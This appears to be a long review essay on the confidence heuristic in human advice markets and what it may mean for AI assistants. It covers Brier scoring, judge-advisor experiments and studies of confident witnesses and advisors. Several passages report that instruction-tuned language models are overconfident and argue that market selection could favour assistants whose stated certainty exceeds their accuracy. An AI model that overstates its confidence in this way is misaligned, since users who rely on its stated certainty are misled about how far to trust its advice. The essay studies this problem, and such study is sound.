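# The confidence heuristic in human advice markets as a precedent for AI assistants

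## Advice markets, confidence and calibration

The confidence heuristic is the mental shortcut of treating an advisor's confidence as a sign of knowledge and accuracy. It matters wherever people choose among advisors, because an advisor who sounds sure without good reason may win clients from one who is more candid about doubt. Psychologists and economists have studied this problem in laboratory experiments and in the records of pundits, analysts and forecasters. It now also arises with AI assistants, which give medical, financial and legal advice alongside human professionals.

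### What buyers pay for

An advice market is any setting in which people choose among advisors and reward them with money, attention or continued use. A patient who pays a specialist takes part in one, as does a viewer who keeps watching the same television pundit. The buyer gets a statement about something they do not know and some indication of how far to rely on it. Much of the value is in that indication. For example, a landlord who hears that a tenant will "probably" pay needs to know how probable that is before setting the deposit.

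Buyers have trouble judging advice when they pay for it. Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Buyers can inspect a search good, such as a chair, before paying. They learn the quality of an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, by consuming it, and they may never learn the quality of a credence good. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) defines credence goods as goods where an expert knows more than the consumer about the quality the consumer needs. For example, a driver whose car runs again after an expensive repair cannot tell whether a cheaper one would have worked.

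In *Credence goods in the literature*, Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) classify financial advice as a credence good and review evidence of how badly markets for such goods can work. In one field experiment, a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. In cases like this, the expert earns more from the wrong recommendation. But advisors can also be overconfident without a financial motive. An advisor can sincerely believe that a forecast is 95% certain, and a buyer who doesn't know enough to make the forecast usually can't check that figure either.

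Some advice is easier to check than a car repair. Someone who buys a forecast of rain tomorrow will have accuracy feedback, meaning information on whether a particular piece of advice was right, within a day. But the feedback arrives after the purchase, and a single outcome is weak evidence of an advisor's reliability, since even an advisor who is rightly 95% sure will be wrong about one time in 20. A track record, which is an advisor's accumulated, checkable history of right and wrong advice, would be stronger evidence, if someone has kept one.

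Buyers who have neither must rely on cues, such as the advisor's confidence or agreement with the buyer's own opinion. Jaquiery examines agreement in the chapter *Psychology of advisor choice*. Agreement is a sensible cue up to a point, because more accurate people agree with each other more often, provided they are right more often than chance. Yet in an earlier experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung, which Jaquiery sets out to extend, participants without feedback gave more weight to the advisor who agreed with them more, even when both advisors were equally accurate.

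Buyers of AI products face a similar difficulty. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small experimental market in which participants worked on tasks such as spotting deceptive hotel reviews. They could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Participants who had no information about quality used the systems too little when poor ones were rare and too much when poor ones were common, and they learned only slightly over ten rounds. When the researchers showed an accuracy score for each system, participants avoided most of the poor ones, and the gain was large enough to offset a doubling in their number. The experiment made learning hard because experience with one system did not narrow the choice in later rounds. Someone who uses the same assistant every day has a better chance of learning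 how good it is. None of the systems sounded more certain than the others, so the experiment tested the effects of hidden quality in general and did not test the confidence heuristic.

### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

Confidence is how certain an advisor claims to be about a piece of advice, and accuracy is how often the advice proves right. Calibration is the match between them. If a calibrated advisor makes many claims with 70% confidence, about 70% of them will be true. Calibration therefore cannot be judged from a single claim. An advisor may also abstain, which means declining to answer because they do not know.

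Overconfidence here means stating more certainty than one's accuracy warrants. Psychologists have used the word more loosely. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that researchers had studied three different things under the name:

- overestimation, as when a student believes that five quiz answers were right and only three were;
- overplacement, the mistaken belief that one did better than other people;
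- overprecision, or excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate.

Overprecision is the form of overconfidence closest to what concerns a buyer of advice. Researchers usually demonstrate it by asking for a range that the participant is 90% sure contains some figure, such as the length of the Nile. The true figure lies inside such ranges less than half the time. In a more common method, participants rate their confidence in each answer separately. Moore and Healy warn that this method cannot separate overprecision from overestimation, because participants who are too sure of an answer also overestimate their own performance. The distinction matters less to a buyer, because the stated figure is too high in either case. It matters more that these definitions concern beliefs, while a buyer learns only what the advisor chooses to state. An advisor may privately put the chance at 70% and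 say 95% to win the client.

Accuracy and calibration can move in opposite directions. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six language models with and without instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. On a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, instruction tuning raised the share of right answers by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but it also widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy by about 13 points. The researchers measured confidence by the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options, which ordinary users never see. They also used only models that anyone can download, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The figures therefore support the general point better than they describe any leading commercial assistant.

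Advisors also convey confidence through both explicit claims and their manner. A claim of certainty is a statement about likelihood, either a number or a phrase that people can translate into one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes a scale on which "likely" covers 60% to 70% and "almost certain" covers 90% to 100%. A confident manner is whatever else makes an advisor seem sure, such as a steady voice, a quick reply or the absence of hedging. In an AI assistant, it may be a reply that opens with "Certainly" or "Sure", a habit that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues note in instruction-tuned models. Anyone who knows the outcomes can check how often "almost certain" claims were right against the stated range, but an opening "Certainly" doesn't correspond to any particular rate of correct answers. The two forms can also conflict, as when an advisor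 says "70%" in a tone of complete assurance.

### Two advisors who are right equally often

Suppose two advisors each make 100 forecasts and get 70 right, but one always states 95% confidence and the other 70%. A buyer who counts only correct forecasts has no reason to prefer either, although the 70% advisor is calibrated and the 95% advisor is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

The Brier score measures the difference. Brier (1950), a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its simplest form, it is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the predicted event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

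- The 95% advisor: 0.70 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.30 × (0 − 0.95)² = 0.2725
- The 70% advisor: 0.70 × (1 − 0.70)² + 0.30 × (0 − 0.70)² = 0.21

Nearly all of the 95% advisor's score comes from the 30 misses. For an advisor who states the same probability every time, the score simplifies to *h*(1 − *h*) + (*q* − *h*)², where *h* is the share of forecasts that come true and *q* is the stated probability. The first term is 0.21 for both advisors. The second term, the penalty for miscalibration, is zero for the 70% advisor and 0.0625 for the 95% advisor. Someone who said 50% every time, which on a yes-or-no question amounts to no advice, would score 0.25, better than the 95% advisor's 0.2725.

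Brier's own formula adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it gives figures twice as large (0.545 and 0.42) but the same ranking. He wanted a score that forecasters could not game, and wrote that one who forecasts only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". That is true when the forecaster's employer calculates the score, but in a market where nobody does, the forecaster may mislead many clients.

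Miscalibration harms clients when it changes what they do. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and prevents a loss of 50 that the client would otherwise bear if the forecast is wrong. Palmer and Richardson (2014), writing about weather forecasts in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the general rule that a precaution is worth taking if the probability of the loss exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the loss. Here the threshold is 10/50, or 20%. The 95% advisor's client hears of a 5% chance of error and skips the precaution. Since the true chance is 30%, the client loses 0.30 × 50 = 15 on average. The 70% advisor's client hears of a 30% chance of error, takes the precaution and pays 10. Over 100 such decisions, the overconfident advice costs an average of 500 more, although the forecasts were equally good.

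The damage depends on the cost of the precaution relative to the loss. Below 5%, both clients would take the precaution, and above 30%, neither would. The false 95% does harm only between those limits, so some clients of an overconfident advisor will never have cause to complain. Palmer and Richardson, drawing on the meteorologist Allan Murphy, show that a standard skill score derived from the Brier score is equal to the average value of a forecast over all ratios of cost to loss. The same connection holds in the example, where the extra expense for the 95% advisor's client, averaged evenly over every ratio from 0 to 1, is about 3.1% of the loss at stake, exactly half the difference between the two Brier scores.

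Calibration alone does not make an advisor useful, however. The 70% advisor attaches the same number to every forecast, so the client cannot tell which ones to doubt. A more discerning advisor might also get 70 of 100 right, but say 90% on 50 forecasts, of which 45 come true, and 50% on the other 50, of which 25 come true. This advisor's Brier score would be 0.17. The client could skip the precaution on the 90% forecasts and take it on the 50% ones, at an average cost of 7.5. Brier likewise held that forecasts near 0% or 100% are generally the most useful. Buyers thus have a sound reason to want confident advice, and they go wrong only when they pay for confidence that the advisor's accuracy does not support.

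### The judge-advisor experiment

Much of the laboratory evidence on advice comes from a single design. A participant, whom researchers call the judge, makes a first estimate of some quantity, receives an advisor's estimate and then gives a revised one. In a typical study that Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024) describe in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, students dated historical events such as the discovery of the Dead Sea Scrolls, saw another person's answer and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. Researchers then calculate the weight of advice:

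weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it fully. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives the example of a judge who starts at 150, receives advice of 163 and settles on 155. The judge has moved 5 of the 13 points towards the advice, a weight of 0.38. Values below 0 or above 1 are rare, but they can occur, for instance when a judge moves away from the advice.

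Yaniv (2004) found in *Receiving Other People's Advice* that people generally trust themselves more than their advisor. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2023) pooled 129 datasets in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* and found that people gave advice an average weight of 0.39. When a person and their advisor are equally accurate, a weight of 0.5 would usually produce a better estimate, because averaging cancels out some of the error. Responses vary considerably around the average, with many people keeping their own estimate or adopting the advisor's, and others settling halfway between the two.

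The more telling result for advice markets is that the weight judges gave advice depended on how the advisor was described. They moved 32% of the way towards advisors whose description suggested low quality, 37% towards those described neutrally and 48% towards those who seemed good. An experimenter can vary stated confidence in the same way, keeping the advice fixed, and measure how much further judges move.

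Most studies using this method involve students, general-knowledge questions and little money. Løhre and Halkjelsvik studied a Norwegian television game show with prizes of up to 100,000 kroner and found that contestants gave advice an average weight of 0.58, though they chose when to ask for help and often got it from family or friends. A more basic limitation is that the standard experiment assigns the judge an advisor, whereas people in a market choose their own. Jaquiery addressed this by letting participants work with two advisors in turn, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%, before choosing which to consult. *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to machines by comparing advice from human experts, algorithms and systems that combine the two.

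### The question about AI assistants

Developers, the companies that train and sell AI assistants, compete for users much as human advisors compete for clients. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) treats generative AI as a new participant in the markets for credence goods. Through commercial selection, the choices of users and firms make some assistants, and some ways of answering, more common than others. The human precedent might help settle whether people will choose and pay for the assistants that sound surest or for those whose confidence matches their accuracy.

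One view is that selection will favour overconfident assistants, because users will apply the confidence heuristic to them as they do to people. Others expect track records to correct the problem, in line with the calibration hypothesis, the claim that buyers who can see an advisor's errors reward warranted confidence and punish unwarranted confidence. Alternatively, the AI market may differ too much from human advice markets for the precedent to hold, either because people judge assistants by other standards or because performance is measured differently.

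## The view that confident advisors win whether or not they are right

Some researchers expect the most confident advisor to win clients even when that advisor is no more accurate than the rest. They argue that trusting confident people is a reasonable habit among friends and colleagues, and that buyers keep it when they deal with advisors who earn money by winning clients.

### Why the shortcut is sensible between partners

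In *The Confidence Heuristic: A Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Thomas and McFadyen (1995) considered people who must make a joint decision, want the same outcome and hold different evidence. If everyone speaks with a confidence that matches the strength of their evidence, and the group follows whoever is most confident, the group acts on its best evidence without anyone having to explain their evidence to the others.

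Suppose Anna and Ben must choose between two roads. Anna is right about which road is faster 90% of the time, and Ben is right 60% of the time. If they toss a coin whenever they disagree, they will take the faster road 75% of the time. If they follow whoever is surer, they will follow Anna and take it 90% of the time.

Neither of them can gain by exaggerating. If Ben claimed to be 95% sure, Anna would give way, they would take the faster road only 60% of the time, and Ben would be late for the wedding too. In game theory, honest confidence is an equilibrium, because neither does better by departing from it as long as the other keeps to it. But if Ben sincerely overrates his information, the pair will follow the wrong person just as if he had lied, and the research on overprecision that Moore and Healy reviewed suggests that people often overrate what they know.

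Now suppose that a passing driver will pay either Anna or Ben for directions. If Anna says she is 90% sure, Ben earns nothing by admitting he is 60% sure, but he earns the fee by claiming 95%. Anna can then raise her claim to 99%. Once both claim to be certain, the driver can no longer find out by asking that Anna knows more, and might as well pick one of them at random, which leads to the faster road 75% of the time.

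A driver who saw through all this would ignore their claims. Economists call such claims cheap talk because they cost nothing to make, and a fully rational listener gives them little weight when the speaker wants something different from the listener. Incentives alone therefore cannot show that overconfidence wins customers. The view also depends on a psychological claim, that buyers keep following the most confident advisor after the conditions that made this sensible have gone. Buyers may have some reason to do so. If Anna and Ben each add 10 points to their true figures, Anna still sounds more confident, and a driver who follows her picks the better advisor but relies on her too heavily.

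### Preference for the overconfident of two equal advisors

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested a hypothesis from earlier work by Yates and colleagues that people prefer advisors who make extreme confidence judgments. In three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisors who stated how likely each of several stocks was to rise in value. One advisor made moderate judgments and was reasonably well calibrated, while the other made extreme judgments and was overconfident. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*, the advisors rated 24 stocks and got the same number right. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one.

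A correct call here means only that the advisor was on the right side of 50%. Advisors who give a stock a 65% and a 90% chance of rising are both correct if it rises. The 90% forecast is more useful in that case but does more damage if the stock falls, because an investor who trusts it may put in far more money than one who hears 65%. The students were therefore choosing between advisors like the two in the earlier Brier score example.

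Price and Stone also asked why the students had this preference. In the second and third experiments, an advisor's confidence changed how knowledgeable the students thought the advisor was, and in the third it also changed how many correct calls they believed the advisor had made. Both beliefs were related to which advisor the students preferred. The researchers built these results into a quantitative model in which people assume that a more confident advisor knows more and makes more correct calls.

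The mistake about correct calls is more troubling for anyone who hopes that experience will protect buyers. Keeping count for two advisors over 24 stocks is hard, and a buyer who stops counting must rely on an impression. If confidence influences that impression, the buyer will remember the overconfident advisor being right more often than they were. A written scorecard would avoid the problem, but most clients don't keep one.

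To see how such a preference could affect a market, suppose two equally accurate advisors compete for 100 clients. If one advisor is candid and the other overconfident, the clients choose between them as the students did. If the advisors sound alike, the clients split evenly.

| First advisor | Second advisor | Clients of the first | Clients of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | Candid | 50 | 50 |
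| Overconfident | Candid | 67 | 33 |
| Candid | Overconfident | 33 | 67 |
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 50 | 50 |

Each advisor gains about 17 clients by being overconfident, whatever the other does. If both are overconfident, each ends up with 50 clients, as many as when both were candid, but the clients now have two advisors whose figures they cannot trust. Exposure would prevent this only if it drove away enough clients. Against a candid rival, an overconfident advisor could lose a quarter of the 67 clients and still do no worse than by being candid.

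### Selling estimates over repeated rounds

Price and Stone asked students which fictional advisor they would hire. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, set up experimental markets in which real advisors tried to sell their advice. *Being An Expert Doesn't Make You Look Like An Expert. This Does* quotes New Scientist's description of the procedure. Volunteers earned cash for correctly guessing the weight of people in photographs. In each of eight rounds, a guesser bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before choosing, the guesser could see how confident each advisor was, but not which weights the advisor had picked.

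This arrangement resembles paid advice more closely than the judge-advisor experiment does, because the guessers had to choose an advisor before they saw the advice. A client who could read the advice before paying would have no need to buy it, so clients must choose on other grounds. Radzevick and Moore's guessers could judge by the advisors' stated confidence and, after the first round, by whatever they had learned from earlier results.

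In the first study, several advisors competed for the same buyers. The more confident advisors attracted more buyers from the start, and the advisors' answers became increasingly precise over the rounds. Precision is a form of confidence in this task. An advisor who says that someone weighs between 150 and 160 pounds claims to know more than one who says between 130 and 180, and will be wrong more often unless the claim is justified.

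The second study removed the competition by pairing each advisor with one customer, who chose only whether to buy. Advisors were still overconfident, and overconfidence still helped them sell, but the steady rise in precision disappeared. Competition therefore made an existing problem worse. A likely reason is that a lone advisor has to sound better informed only than the customer, which takes about the same confidence in every round. An advisor with three rivals has to sound better informed than all of them, a standard that rises whenever any rival becomes more confident.

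In the third study, Radzevick and Moore let advisors vary in quality and found that competition still drove overconfidence, even though a good advisor has real knowledge to offer and should not need to bluff. The roadside example suggests why. Anna deserves the driver's business at an honest 90%, but once Ben claims 95%, she has to exaggerate too or lose it. Skilled advisors may therefore be as badly calibrated as unskilled ones, in which case a buyer cannot identify them by looking for candour.

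In the later rounds, guessers tended to avoid advisors who had been wrong before, but their preference for confident advisors more than outweighed this effect. The two effects are connected, because an advisor who narrows a range from 50 pounds to 10 attracts more buyers at once and then misses more often. Guessers' avoidance of advisors who had missed could therefore have corrected the market, but it did not do so within eight rounds. However, even a guesser who remembered everything had seen at most seven earlier results before the last purchase. That is very little evidence about anyone's reliability, so a longer game might have ended differently.

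The experiment also left out much of what surrounds real advice. Free markets often have reviewers, professional bodies, courts and long-standing clients who talk to each other. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, which quotes the same New Scientist report, includes a passage that attributes the result to the way human psychology works in a free market, but Radzevick and Moore tested buyers who had to judge confident sellers by themselves. Their results are strongest as evidence about markets where those other checks are weak.

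### Why candid advisors find it hard to hold out

Advisors who would prefer to be candid face pressure from both buyers and colleagues. According to Van Zant (2021), many researchers think overconfident advice is common because buyers fail to hold advisors accountable for it. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) give two further reasons. Advisors, like people in general, tend to be too sure of their own estimates, and they may also overstate their confidence on purpose because they expect to be rewarded for confidence or penalized for doubt. Gaertig and Simmons accept that published research gives this expectation some support.

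People adjust their stated confidence when they can gain from it. Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013) had participants take an IQ test, tell each other how confident they were about their scores, and decide whether to enter a two-player tournament that the higher scorer would win. When scaring off the other player was the best strategy, men inflated their stated confidence. When it paid to lure the other player in, both men and women understated it. The speakers were trying to influence rivals rather than attract clients, so the experiment differs from a market for advice. It still supports the assumption that stated confidence is partly strategic and that a listener should not read it as a plain report of belief.

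Overconfidence can also spread without any such calculation. *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence*, by Cheng, Anderson and colleagues, reports evidence from six studies that people adjust their view of their own abilities to the confidence that others around them display. Participants randomly assigned to work in pairs came to resemble each other in how far they overrated their own performance. If the same thing happens in a brokerage or a consulting firm, a new recruit who joins confident colleagues may become sincerely overconfident. A client who looked for signs of dishonesty would then find none.

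Selection could produce the same outcome even if no advisor ever changed. Suppose a profession begins with equal numbers of candid and overconfident advisors, each overconfident advisor attracts twice as many clients as each candid one, and the number of each kind grows or shrinks in proportion to its clients. The ratio of overconfident to candid advisors would go from 1:1 to 2:1 after one round, 4:1 after two and 8:1 after three, when almost nine in ten advisors would be overconfident. Real professions change more slowly, and for many other reasons, but this calculation explains why holders of this view do not think honest individuals can solve the problem by setting a good example.

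### Whether overconfident people lose standing when others find out

*A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence* (Anderson, Brion, Moore and Kennedy, 2012) proposes that people so often think themselves better than others because the belief helps them gain status, meaning respect and influence from other members of their group. The first three of its six studies found that overconfident people gained higher status, both in groups that had just met and in groups that had worked together for longer. These findings bear on the objection that overconfident people will eventually embarrass themselves.

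In the fourth study, overconfident people spoke more, sounded surer and seemed more relaxed, which made them look competent. Competent people do these things too, so an observer with no other information could not easily tell overconfident people from competent ones. The last two studies found that people who wanted status more were also more overconfident, including when the researchers had created that desire.

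In those studies, the other group members had little chance to discover how able anyone really was. *When Overconfidence Is Revealed to Others* (Kennedy, Anderson and Moore, 2013) tested whether exposure would cancel the status that overconfident people had gained. In three studies, group members learned how well the overconfident person had actually performed, and they still viewed that person positively. The researchers concluded that the status benefits of overconfidence outweighed any costs.

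This is the best evidence that confident people keep their status after their overconfidence is exposed, but it applies to advice markets only indirectly. Both papers concern people who overrate their ability compared with others, which Moore and Healy call overplacement. An advisor can do this without overstating the probability of a particular forecast, and vice versa. Status ratings also don't show whether people would pay for someone's next forecast, since people can still like or respect a friend whose restaurant tips they have stopped following. Group members who forgave an overconfident colleague had usually lost little by trusting that person, whereas a client may have lost savings.

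### How far the experiments can carry the argument

Most of this evidence comes from settings where little was at stake. Price and Stone's participants were all college students who judged invented advisors. Radzevick and Moore paid for correct guesses, but a guesser who chose a bad advisor lost only a chance at a small reward. Someone choosing a surgeon or a pension adviser has more reason to check but may not be able to, since the quality of an operation is harder to judge than a list of 24 stock forecasts. Higher stakes might also increase dependence on advisors. The game-show contestants whom Løhre and Halkjelsvik studied gave advice more weight than laboratory participants usually do, although nobody varied how confident the advisors sounded.

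The studies also depend heavily on a few connected researchers, so the evidence is less independent than the number of papers suggests. Moore worked on the market experiments, both papers on status and the research on how overconfidence spreads. This overlap does not make the findings wrong, and Price and Stone reached a similar conclusion with a different method. In experiments with other designs, participants have also turned against a confident person whose errors were obvious.

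*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* identifies people who tend to think reflectively as an exception to the confidence heuristic. They rated moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, both when judging a single forecaster and when choosing between forecasters. The pattern appeared in financial advice, product performance and sports. It disappeared when other cues suggested that the situation itself was highly certain, which makes sense because an expert would then have little reason for doubt.

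The same work found that people took variation in an advisor's confidence as another sign of expertise. An advisor could appear more expert by being less confident on average and varying more from one prediction to the next. This is a better cue for buyers than average confidence, since a real expert should be surer about some questions than others. A calculating advisor could fake this cue too, by making some modest forecasts along with the bold ones, but would at least have to stop claiming certainty about everything.

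Thoughtful people are not necessarily immune to the appeal of confident advisors. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that students with a greater need for cognition, a taste for effortful thinking, were more inclined to prefer the extreme advisor. So were those who scored higher on right-wing authoritarianism, a measure that includes deference to authority. Enjoying mental effort is different from stopping to question a first impression, so the two findings may both be right. Having educated clients does not guarantee that candid advisors will prosper.

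### What the view predicts for AI assistants

If this view is right, AI developers are in the same position as the four volunteers who sold weight estimates. Of two assistants that are right equally often, the one that sounds surer would attract more users and subscriptions. Users would prefer replies that don't hedge, and would leave an assistant that abstains when it doesn't know for one that guesses. They would also overestimate how often the surer assistant had been right, because they would remember its answers the way Price and Stone's students remembered the extreme advisor's calls.

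If users prefer the more confident of two versions of an assistant and the developer keeps the version they prefer, commercial selection will favour overconfidence even if no developer wants it, much as it did among the imaginary advisors whose ratio went from 1:1 to 8:1. A developer who would rather sell a candid assistant faces the same problem as the candid advisor in the table, who keeps 33 clients out of 100 when the rival is overconfident. If Radzevick and Moore's third study is a guide, better technology would not remove this pressure. An assistant with more knowledge could honestly claim more confidence, but it would still have to sound surer than its competitors.

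A confident assistant should lose some users when it makes mistakes, but not enough to erase its advantage over less confident ones. This prediction depends most on the details of the experiments. The guessers chose an advisor each round, while many people choose an assistant once and then ask it hundreds of questions, so they have much longer to notice mistakes. People who hold this view can reply that hundreds of answers on unrelated subjects are harder to score than eight guesses about weight, particularly when the user never learns the right answer.

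*Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) sets out a plan to compare overconfidence in humans and large language models, the systems behind most AI assistants. Both would be asked to spread their belief over a range of possible values, and the spread would be measured by its mean absolute deviation, the average distance of those values from their centre. A spread narrower than the true one counts as overprecision. Whether users reward assistants for being too sure is a separate question. To test that, researchers would also need to know which assistants people choose when accuracy is equal but expressed confidence differs.

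The view also implies that competition may not improve assistants, contrary to the usual expectation. A single dominant assistant would only have to persuade people that it knows more than they do, like the advisors in Radzevick and Moore's paired study. Several similar assistants would each have to sound surer than the others, so their expressed confidence should rise from one release to the next even if their accuracy stayed the same.

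## The view that buyers punish unwarranted confidence and accept stated uncertainty

Other researchers agree that people trust a confident stranger, but they expect that trust to fade once the stranger turns out to be wrong, and to fade faster than it would for someone who had admitted doubt. Some also think that admitting uncertainty hurts advisors less than advisors fear, because buyers dislike advisors who seem hesitant but have little against advice given as a probability or a range.

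### Witnesses who make mistakes

The evidence on exposed errors began with court testimony. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on whether a mistake harms a confident witness more than an uncertain one. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes them. In one, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. When the witness made no mistake, students found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted uncertainty. In other versions, the witness gave a time for the thief leaving the victim's room that was an hour and a half earlier than the time the victim gave, and students then found the confident witness less credible than the uncertain one. An uncertain prosecution witness who made this mistake was as likely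 to lead to a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made none.

Only about a dozen students read each version, so the second experiment, with 103 participants, matters more. Participants compared two witnesses with conflicting accounts of a car accident, and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants favoured the unconfident one. They seem to have concluded from a mistake unrelated to the accident that the confident witness was a poor judge of their own knowledge, and discounted the rest of the testimony.

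Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, explained such results by what they called the presumption of calibration. In their account, people without other information assume that a speaker's confidence shows how likely the speaker is to be right. Once they have evidence of how well the speaker's confidence matches accuracy, they rely on that evidence instead. This account and the confidence heuristic both predict that listeners will favor the more confident speaker at a first meeting. They differ only on what happens after listeners find out who was right.

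A mistake should reduce a listener's trust more when the speaker claimed high confidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is an 80% chance that a speaker is calibrated and a 20% chance that the speaker is bluffing, and that bluffers are right half the time whatever confidence they claim. A calibrated speaker who claims 95% confidence is wrong one time in 20, so a mistake strongly suggests bluffing, and the listener's belief that the speaker is calibrated should fall from 80% to 29%. A calibrated speaker who claims 60% confidence is wrong two times in five, so a mistake is much weaker evidence of bluffing, and the listener's belief should fall only to 76%.

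| | Chance that the next 95% claim is right | Chance that the next 60% claim is right |
|---|---|---|
| Before any mistake | 86% | 58% |
| After one mistake | 63% | 58% |
| After two mistakes | 52% | 57% |

For this listener, one mistake removes most of the confident speaker's lead and a second reverses it. Tenney and MacCoun's participants were harsher and changed their preference after a single mistake, but a listener who was more suspicious from the start would also have changed sooner.

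People may need to pay attention to notice calibration. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes an experiment with two witnesses who were each right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, while the other was confident when right and unsure when wrong. Both then described further facts with confidence. Undistracted adults believed the witness who had been unsure when wrong, but adults distracted by another task believed the one who was always confident, as did children aged five and six. Jurors are supposed to concentrate on testimony, but someone who asks for advice while doing something else may respond more like the distracted adults.

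### Advisors with a visible record

The witness experiments used invented cases, and the participants were not choosing a paid advisor. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested the calibration hypothesis on advice, with prizes for accuracy and a task like the one in Radzevick and Moore's markets. In the first of two studies, 184 participants, most of them students, estimated the weights of ten people from head-and-shoulders photographs. They divided their confidence among 14 ten-pound bands, received advice and could then revise their estimates. They knew that the advisor had seen a full-body picture and so had better information. The advisor named one band and gave a percentage, such as 65% confidence that the person weighed between 90 and 99 pounds.

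Each participant had one of four fictional advisors. Two claimed 95% confidence on average, and the other two 30%. In each pair, one advisor named the right weight band for the first five photographs and the other missed by two to four bands every time. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. For the remaining five, all the advisors gave correct advice without a percentage, and participants got no feedback, so the researchers could see whether earlier impressions lasted. At the end, participants rated the advisor on six items such as competence, trust and reliability, which the researchers averaged into a credibility score.

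| First five pieces of advice | Advisor claimed 95% on average | Advisor claimed 30% on average |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| All wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Confidence raised the credibility of an accurate advisor by 0.33 and lowered that of an inaccurate one by 0.61. Averaged across accurate and inaccurate advisors, it made no reliable difference. The advisor who was right but claimed only 30% confidence also lost a little credibility. Sah and colleagues suggest that participants may have attributed some of that advisor's success to luck.

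Participants moved 84% of the way towards advisors who had been right and 54% of the way towards those who had been wrong. The advisor's confidence had no reliable effect on persuasion, even during the first five photographs, when participants could see the percentages. An overconfident advisor lost more reputation than a modest advisor with the same poor record, but no more influence. Both matter in a market, because reputation affects who gets hired and influence affects what clients do. The result counts against the confidence heuristic on both measures, but supports the calibration hypothesis only on reputation.

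The errors in this experiment were unusually easy to see. An advisor whose 95% claims were well calibrated would miss five times in a row only about three times in ten million. Overconfident advisors outside the laboratory are more likely to resemble the one in the Brier score example, who says 95% and is right 70% of the time. About one client in six would see that advisor get five straight forecasts right. Participants also had no rival advisor to compare and did not have to look for the results. In the second study, confident advisors regained their influence when feedback was missing or participants had to pay for it.

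### Why words cost more than manner

Confident witnesses lost their credibility when their overconfidence was exposed, but exposure did little harm to the overconfident group members whom Kennedy, Anderson and Moore had studied. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) suggested that the difference lay in how people had expressed their confidence. The witnesses stated it in words, while the group members mostly showed it through posture and tone of voice. In another experiment they cite, employers' usual preference for confident job applicants disappeared when the applicants turned out to have explicitly exaggerated an important skill.

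To test the idea, Tenney and Meikle's team asked 444 people online to choose a partner for a game of reading emotions from faces, where the partner's score would affect the participant's chance of winning $50. Some participants read statements from two candidates about a practice round. One candidate was confident of having done better than the vast majority, and the other expected to have scored below average. The other participants watched videos in which the candidates talked about themselves without mentioning the practice round. The confident candidate spread his arms over the backs of the neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one looked down and spoke softly.

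Before they saw any scores, 68% of the participants who had read statements chose the confident candidate, as did 69% of those who had watched videos. Everyone then learned that both candidates had scored below average. Support for the confident candidate fell to 40% among the readers but only to 67% among the viewers. The researchers repeated the experiment with 201 people and a harder task, guessing ages, and got much the same result. A version with female candidates produced the same pattern.

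Participants also rated how much they wanted to work with each candidate, from 1 to 6, and these ratings show a difference between the cautious candidates that the choices do not. The candidate who had predicted a below-average score had an average rating of 3.19 both before and after participants learned of the bad result. The one who merely looked timid fell from 3.07 to 2.45. An explicit warning protected a candidate when the bad result came in a way that a nervous manner did not, which is an argument for stating doubt in words.

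Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability. Nobody can tell from a loud voice whether the speaker is 60% or 95% confident, or even whether the confidence is about the task in question, so a speaker who never claimed to be sure can later deny having been sure. Words are also easier to repeat, which matters when clients talk to each other. In a later experiment, a confident manner also became a liability when the researchers tied it to a specific claim that could prove false.

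That exception matters for advice. The confident man in the video had talked about where he was from, so viewers had no particular reason to think he had been wrong about anything. But when an advisor confidently says that a share price will double, a client can check the claim. A confident manner should protect an advisor best when the advice is vague, as when a consultant sounds sure about a company's general direction but never forecasts a figure.

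### Hesitant advisors and uncertain advice

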